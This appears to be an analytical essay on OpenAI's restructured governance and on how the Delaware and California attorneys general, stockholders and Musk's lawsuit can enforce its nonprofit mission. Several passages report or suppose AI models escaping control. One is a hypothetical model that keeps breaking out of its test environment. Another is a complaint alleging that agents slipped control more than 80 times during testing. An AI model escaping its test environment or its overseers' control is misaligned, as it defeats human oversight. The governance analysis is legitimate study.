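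In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument is reasonable, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, and a separate board of outsiders could easily end up as poorly informed as the board of 2023. Fried and Reiter even treat the overlap as a strength for the Foundation, since its directors run the company themselves instead of supervising someone else's board.

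Not For Private Gain argues that the company could end up influencing the Foundation instead. If most of the Foundation's directors come to think of themselves mainly as company directors, the power to replace the company's board would not constrain them, because they would have to use it against themselves. It would then mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, when Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's assets, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights of this kind, and suggested that the aim might be to fend off an unwanted takeover. The company's directors are also paid, as Axios pointed out, and have a financial reason to want it to do well.

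The overlap between the two boards matters less for the committee than for the full board. A committee member voting on a model launch may lawfully consider only the mission, whichever board is meeting. When the same person votes on advertising, they must put the mission first as a Foundation director but balance it against profit as a company director, and no outsider can tell which duty decided the vote.

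### Too little control, or too much

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper from UCLA, argues that OpenAI's safeguards create real friction but fire "on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and the law protects their directors when they give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, so the same law now protects its directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. The directors also have no clear standard to meet, because nobody can measure how far a decision departs from benefiting all of humanity.

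Goldblatt thinks the greatest dangers would never reach a formal checkpoint. Commercial pressure can build up over many small decisions, an executive can act alone, or a government can make demands that no company can refuse. His test case is the confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic, which has weaker structural protections than OpenAI, resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction.

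One comparison of two companies can't really show whether leadership or structure explains the difference between them. OpenAI's committee may also have objected in private, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. The argument about small decisions is more convincing, because the Hugging Face break-in followed a series of small decisions, and no release was waiting for approval.

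Fried and Reiter, considering the investors' side, warn that the Foundation's directors could do too much as well as too little, which is what most critics fear, because they answer to no investor and nobody can pay them for serving the mission well. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would end sales by its Israeli licensee. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The board's decision hurt investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

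Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed firing of Altman, because several safety-minded researchers later left. They think the risk remains under the 2025 structure because the law still allows the Foundation's directors to put profit last. At Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the people who guard its mission.

They also doubt that other companies owned by charities offer much reassurance. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs the company's profits to run a school, so its interests roughly match those of other shareholders, as do those of the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Mozilla, which OpenAI's lawyers had cited as a model, has no outside investors at all. OpenAI is therefore very unusual in combining a charity in control, investors with most of the equity, and a mission that may require giving up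 profit.

Two failures are a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. No one knows how safe OpenAI would be today if the board had never tried to fire Altman. But their reading of the certificate is useful to the Foundation's defenders, because it comes from scholars who think the Foundation has too much power on paper. Fried and Reiter don't expect the Foundation to use that power against investors soon. The new directors were presumably chosen partly because they would behave differently from the old ones, and rival companies have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good. Engineers could also take a blocked project to another company, and nothing in the California memorandum would stop them.

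## Who can enforce the Foundation's duties, and how?

No stockholder can remove the Foundation's directors. If they neglect the mission, charity law relies mainly on state attorneys general to hold them to it.

### Why the public can't sue

A person normally needs standing to sue, meaning an injury or a legal right of their own. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. If everyone could sue, the directors would spend their time in court, and one plaintiff could settle for terms that the rest would reject. The law avoids this by having the attorney general sue on the public's behalf, but if the attorney general doesn't act, usually nobody else can sue.

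Directors might be an exception, because OpenAI's early bylaws made them the nonprofit's only members, and members of a Delaware nonprofit can sometimes sue on its behalf. If directors are still members, one who lost a vote on safety might be able to take the matter to court.

The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties and the state has authority to enforce them. Attorney General Kathy Jennings can sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The court can block or undo a transaction, order directors to follow the charity's purpose, and make them repay losses they caused. In an extreme case, Jennings can ask the court to revoke the Foundation's charter.

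California's authority comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the act gives the Attorney General primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, and it covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta can investigate, subpoena records, and ask a state court to enforce the charity's purpose or recover its property.

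Dissolving the Foundation, which Public Citizen raised as a possibility, would be an awkward remedy. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that the remaining assets would have to go to another charity or to a government for public purposes. Someone would then have to decide who should control OpenAI instead.

### Leverage before and after the deal

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in May 2025 that the attorneys general had their best chance to protect the mission before the restructuring went through. OpenAI needed them not to object, and its investors had set a deadline, so even a delay would have hurt OpenAI. After the deal, she said, the attorneys general would still supervise the nonprofit, but "they won't have control over the operations", so they would have to press the Foundation to put pressure on the company.

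Rob Wiblin, the show's host, pointed out that the nonprofit might then reply that it no longer had the power to tell the company what to do. The powers the Foundation kept in October mostly rule out that excuse.

Delaware's involvement surprised Chan Loui more than California's. She said California tends to intervene in large transactions because charities have to give notice of them, and as she understood it, Bonta's office asked OpenAI for documents before OpenAI had given any notice. Delaware, she said, is usually "pretty hands off". According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, in reaction to news of the planned conversion.

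In both states, a proposed deal got the attorney general's attention. If a board slowly stopped supervising its company, there would be no such deal, and the attorneys general would have to notice the problem themselves.

Enforcing these duties takes staff, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in 2024 that the "depleted budgets of state and federal regulators" would make it hard for them to intervene effectively. The 2025 negotiations went better than this warning suggested because Delaware could afford outside advisers. But supervising an AI laboratory year after year is harder than paying for one review.

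### Notice without a veto

The California memorandum requires senior people from the company to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require members of the Safety and Security Committee to attend, although they would know the most about whether the Foundation was using its safety powers.

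The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares in another way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

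The notice requirement gives Bonta a right to know about a change but not to veto it. A sale of the company can go ahead after 21 days unless he persuades the Foundation to drop it or a judge to stop it. Notice is still useful because a court can block a merger much more easily than it can unwind one. OpenAI also can't start the 21-day period with a vague letter, since a notice that lacks the required information doesn't count as filed.

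The Foundation must also tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Delaware secured a similar promise of advance notice for significant changes in corporate governance.

Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the four changes on the list. The memorandum doesn't make the Foundation pay for an AI specialist to find out why a dangerous test went wrong, so his office would have to pay for the kind of expertise it is least likely to have.

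Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so OpenAI can't drop its promises once its shares are trading. Bonta reserved all his rights, and he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If it turned out that OpenAI hadn't met that condition, he could argue that he was free to challenge the deal without ending the agreement. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

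### If the board ignores a safety problem

Suppose a new model keeps breaking out of its test environment, the company goes on testing it, and the Foundation's board does nothing.

Bonta could raise this at a quarterly meeting and subpoena the board's minutes and the company's safety reports. He could demand that the safety committee investigate, require stronger safeguards, or halt the work. If the committee refused, he could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum and the directors' duties. Jennings could seek a similar order in Delaware. A judge would probably be more willing to make the board hire staff, obtain reports and hold a proper vote than to ban a particular model, because judges are used to deciding whether directors did their job but have no special ability to tell which AI systems are safe.

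A failure of oversight would be hard to prove. Delaware courts generally hold directors liable for poor oversight only if the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI has a safety committee, so an attorney general would probably have to show that the directors knew about the danger.

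Making individual directors pay would be difficult if executives never told them what was happening, and it is unclear whether executives told them about the Hugging Face break-in. An attorney general might do better by asking for changes in how the board works.

A conflict of interest can be easier to prove, because documents show who owned what. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. It reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Such a contract can be lawful if directors without a stake approve it or the terms are fair, but an attorney general would at least know which records to request.

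### What California has done since the deal

In February 2026, Bonta was setting up an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The program should ease the shortage of expertise somewhat. He later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

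On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

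OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The attorney general's claims are still allegations, but he had a written promise of "timely information" and now says in court that he can't get it. This suggests that the memorandum's softer terms may be hard to enforce.

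The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. Bonta could therefore sue the company directly instead of working through the Foundation. Chan Loui's point about lost leverage still holds for charity law, but a state can use other laws against a company that endangers the public.

The suit has less to do with the charitable purpose. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He could win all of that without a ruling on whether the Foundation's directors put the mission first, because he could bring much the same claims against an AI laboratory with no charity overseeing it. Bonta is also both the Foundation's supervisor and its opponent in court. The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would indirectly bear about a quarter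 of whatever the company had to pay.

### Stockholders who want more profit

Private parties can sue in a few situations. For example, stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce its directors' balancing duty under Delaware's public benefit corporation law. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was worth $10 billion, so going public would let far more investors bring these suits.

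Investor lawsuits may not help the charity. Investors are most likely to sue because they think the directors gave up too much profit, and winning would push the company further from its mission. When Wiblin raised this risk in May 2025, Chan Loui answered that OpenAI should spell out in advance which rights investors don't have. OpenAI did so for safety and security, where the mission-only rule leaves directors no competing interests to balance. Investors could still sue on other subjects, although courts give directors wide latitude.

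An investor who cared about the mission could also sue the directors for neglecting it. The Foundation owns more than enough stock to do this itself, but it has little reason to sue directors it can replace.

### Musk's lawsuit

A donor usually has no right to enforce a charity's duties after making a gift. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to avoid this limit by arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had broken it. He also claimed that they and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had put no restrictions on his gifts, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. They also told the jury that two state attorneys general oversee the Foundation.

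Musk sought damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. His lawyers said he would donate any damages, about $150 billion, to the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them to drop the case or proceed on the understanding that Musk himself would receive the money. This is a weakness of relying on a private plaintiff, because an attorney general who recovers a charity's property recovers it for the charity.

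On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. According to Fortune (2026), Musk had missed a three-year deadline, and the judge dismissed the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims as "untimely".

The verdict did not decide anything about control, because the jurors answered only questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) reports. They never weighed the expert testimony on OpenAI's structure from witnesses such as David Schizer and Daniel Hemel. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". OpenAI therefore won the case without the court approving what it did with the charity.

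Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even a successful appeal might resolve only the question of when the deadline began to run.

The deadline that defeated Musk's claim doesn't apply to Bonta, because California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust. Bonta kept out of Musk's case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that he asked the judge in early 2025 to dismiss him from it, partly by arguing that the Constitution limits suits against states in federal court. So Bonta, the official best placed to bring the charitable-trust claim, has not had it tested in court either.

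### Proposals for stronger enforcement

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), published during the trial, asked Bonta to reopen the agreement because of what the testimony had revealed. The memorandum lets him do so only if the new evidence shows that OpenAI withheld or misstated something material in 2025. Disappointing conduct since then would be a reason to enforce the agreement rather than undo it.

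Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that corporate structure can do much by itself. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), her report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and separately discusses ways to enforce their missions. She concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", despite their different legal forms. If she is right, outside pressure matters more than the details of who appoints whom.

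In May 2025, Chan Loui proposed that an outside body, perhaps academics or an AI watchdog with no financial interest in the industry, fill some of the nonprofit's board seats. These directors would see problems long before an attorney general did and would be harder for the company's executives to win over. The California memorandum doesn't require such seats.
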